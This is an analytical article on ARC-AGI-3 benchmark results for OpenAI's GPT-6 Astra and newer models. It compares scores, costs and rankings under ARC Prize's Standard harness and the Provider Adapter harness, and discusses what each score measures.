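The gap between the two harnesses shrinks from 80.5 points at low effort to 35.9 at maximum. With more reasoning before each move, Astra could probably reconstruct more of what the Standard harness had discarded. It had much less to reconstruct in the Provider Adapter harness, where effort made little difference. The six adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of one another, and each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points, so the 99.9% at high effort doesn't show that high effort works better than maximum.

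Press reports usually compared the best score from each harness, though the two scores came from different reasoning levels. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes correctly labeled the 62.7% as a maximum-effort result and the 99.9% as a high-effort one. The 37.2-point difference is close to the gap between the harnesses at maximum effort, but at high effort the gap was 45.1 points.

The results with reasoning switched off don't fit the trend. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as much at "none" as at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the harness's handling of memory might. A model that can't reason privately may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize ran each test only once, but the difference of 17.7 points is equivalent to nearly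 ten full games, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The same row gives some evidence about the separate effects of retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI tested only together in July. If Astra produced no private reasoning at "none", there was none to retain. Most of the 61.5-point gap at that level must then come from how the two harnesses handle long conversations, most likely from compaction. This is an inference from a single pair of runs, because ARC Prize published no test with only one of the features on.

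The cost of the adapter runs also fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at maximum. Reasoning tokens cost money, but each move also adds to the bill because it requires sending the conversation to the model again. A model that thinks longer and needs fewer moves can therefore cost less overall.

ARC Prize also compared speed and token use on games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning level, which gave 167 pairs of game and level across the public and semi-private sets. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast overall and used 49% fewer tokens. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six levels, the comparison covers only about a third of the 480 possible pairs. It leaves out every game that Astra failed in the Standard harness, which are probably the games where it most needed a better memory. The 49% figure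 also isn't comparable to OpenAI's July finding that Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because ARC Prize counted all tokens, including those sent to the model.

### Twelve runs above the spending limit

ARC Prize's policy caps its spending at $10,000 per semi-private evaluation run. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that, ranging from 73% over the limit to nearly five times the limit. The six Standard runs cost about $240,000 in total, and the six adapter runs cost about $118,000.

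Runs had exceeded the $10,000 limit before. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so in June, ARC Prize announced a hard maximum cost per game. Sol's run in July then cost close to $20,000. ARC Prize's leaderboard, according to its notes, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, yet ARC Prize refers readers of its Astra post there for the results.

Part of the discrepancy may arise because ARC Prize calculates costs at retail prices. It accepts donated API credits from AI companies, so it may have spent less than the calculated cost. Its policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to retail cost or to money spent, and ARC Prize gave no reason for the exception in its post on Astra.

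Strict enforcement of a $10,000 budget would have affected the two harnesses unequally. The budget would have covered about 38% of the cheapest Astra run in the Standard harness, which was the one at maximum effort, and 58% of the cheapest run in the Provider Adapter harness. At maximum effort, Astra's runs cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $315 in the Provider Adapter harness, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

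### Scores up to December 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its annual competition on 4 December. The news site Paktechstan reported on them in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which includes pairs of scores for newer commercial models and attributes the scores to ARC Prize's tests. The foundation's own results list shows only one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and doesn't name the harness, although the foundation promises clear labels in its policy. The list can still confirm some of the figures.

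| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Score on ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100.00% |

The reported adapter scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match ARC Prize's list, though the list gives one figure for GPT-6.2 without separating its Astra and Sol versions. The Standard scores of 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2% come only from Paktechstan's report.

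Anthropic almost certainly has an adapter score as well. If Fable 5.2 leads the Standard results with 81.2%, its 97.72% on ARC Prize's list must come from the Provider Adapter harness, the only other condition in the policy. ARC Prize doesn't say so on the list, and Paktechstan gives no adapter figure for the model.

By the same reasoning, every listed score above 81.2% must come from the Provider Adapter harness, including the 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the 96.37% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Lower scores could come from either harness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.44%, which would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if it is a Standard score but far behind the leaders if it is an adapter score.

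The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 in the Provider Adapter harness. The 2-point gap amounts to little more than one game, and the four adapter scores in the table all fall between 97% and 100%. A level can earn up to 115%, so a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game, and GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored 100% without matching the human baseline on every level.

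### Equal software or equal footing

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that equal conditions make scores comparable across providers. It also argues that a future AGI should be able to work under those conditions, since a system that can acquire any skill should also be able to learn what to write down.

However, identical software doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI argued in its July post that its own models do worse when they lose their private reasoning, and the December figures are consistent with this. When models moved from the Provider Adapter harness to the Standard one, scores fell by about 48 points for Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and probably 16 or 17 for Fable 5.2. All of these models finish nearly everything when they have their provider's memory features, so they can evidently work out the games. Their scores in the Standard harness probably differ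 mostly because some models play better with a poor memory, which includes taking better notes.

Note-taking is a real skill that benefits people who use AI for long projects. But Argon's 49.8% doesn't mean that the model can't work out half of the games. That interpretation was more plausible in July, when there were no official scores with memory features to compare.

Human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves, which is a reason to use the Provider Adapter harness when comparing models with them. ARC Prize seems to have accepted this in practice, because it based its claim that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" on an adapter run. In that run, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize published no such comparison for the Standard harness, which it thinks should be enough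 for a future AGI.

The adapter is also cheaper and faster. Astra scored 98.6% for $17,332 with it, compared with 62.7% for $26,098 without it. OpenAI's argument that tests should resemble everyday use is strongest here, because a developer who knew about the two features would have no reason to run the model without them. On that basis, the adapter score is the better guide to what customers can expect.

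The Standard harness has two practical advantages that don't depend on anyone's view of AGI. One is that its scores are now more informative for following progress on these games, because they still separate the best models while the adapter scores are almost at the maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the Standard harness, but the adapter score could rise only from 99.9% to 100%. ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Paktechstan says it hopes to launch in early 2027.

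The other advantage is that researchers can read what the model carries forward. In the game s5i5, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. ARC Prize's analysts could see from such notes how the model represented the game, which they could not do from a compacted conversation.

Neither score shows that a model is an AGI. ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated the point in September. It described the games as narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

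### Did the 99.9% come from a harness?

In her headline, Constantin credited the higher score to the harness, not the model. The strongest evidence for this is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. Constantin concluded that the harness had outperformed the reasoning setting.

That is correct as a comparison of two changes, since giving Astra its provider's memory features helped far more than letting it think longer. But it doesn't follow that the harness solved the games. Retained reasoning consists of the model's own earlier thoughts, and compaction is meant to preserve what the model has seen and worked out. Neither feature, as OpenAI describes it, provides information about what a key does, what counts as winning or how to approach a puzzle game. Astra had to work all of that out itself before these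 features could help it remember.

Astra did well on every game. Its overall score was 99.9% across 55 games, so its shortfalls on individual games add up to about 5.5 percentage points (55 × 0.1), and Astra can't have scored much below 94% on any of them. Scores with a custom harness can be much less even. The Decoder reported that the Duke harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

Changing the model appears to have raised the score more than changing the harness, whichever change is counted first. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's official harness in July, and Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness in September. Replacing the model therefore added about 55 points, and switching to the adapter then added 37. Calculating the gains in the opposite order requires Sol's semi-private score with the two features on, which nobody has published. If that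 score is between 22% and 33%, as rough extrapolations from OpenAI's public-set test suggest, the features would add 14 to 25 points and the new model 67 to 78.

The headline also assumes that the Standard harness shows the model as it is and that the adapter adds something to it. OpenAI would instead call the adapter the normal condition and the Standard harness a handicap. By the headline's logic, the 62.7% came from a harness too, because it depends on a decision to delete the model's reasoning after every move. Both scores measure Astra under stated conditions, and the adapter was necessary but not sufficient for the higher one.

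The description fits custom harnesses better. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize's competition with 72.56%, according to Paktechstan. Entrants in the competition may build whatever they like around an open-source model. The team's prize-winning entry in June used a small model that played by writing and running Python. If its final entry worked similarly, a small model with custom software scored higher on hidden games than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Standard harness, although the competition uses a different set of games.

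Part of the defence of the adapter rests on trust, because outsiders can't read OpenAI's condensed version of a conversation. If a separate model wrote the summary, or if OpenAI had trained the summarizing process on similar games, some of the insight could come from the summary. Nothing published suggests that either is the case. ARC Prize could check by running the games with retained reasoning but no summaries and comparing the scores, at least on games short enough to fit within the context window.
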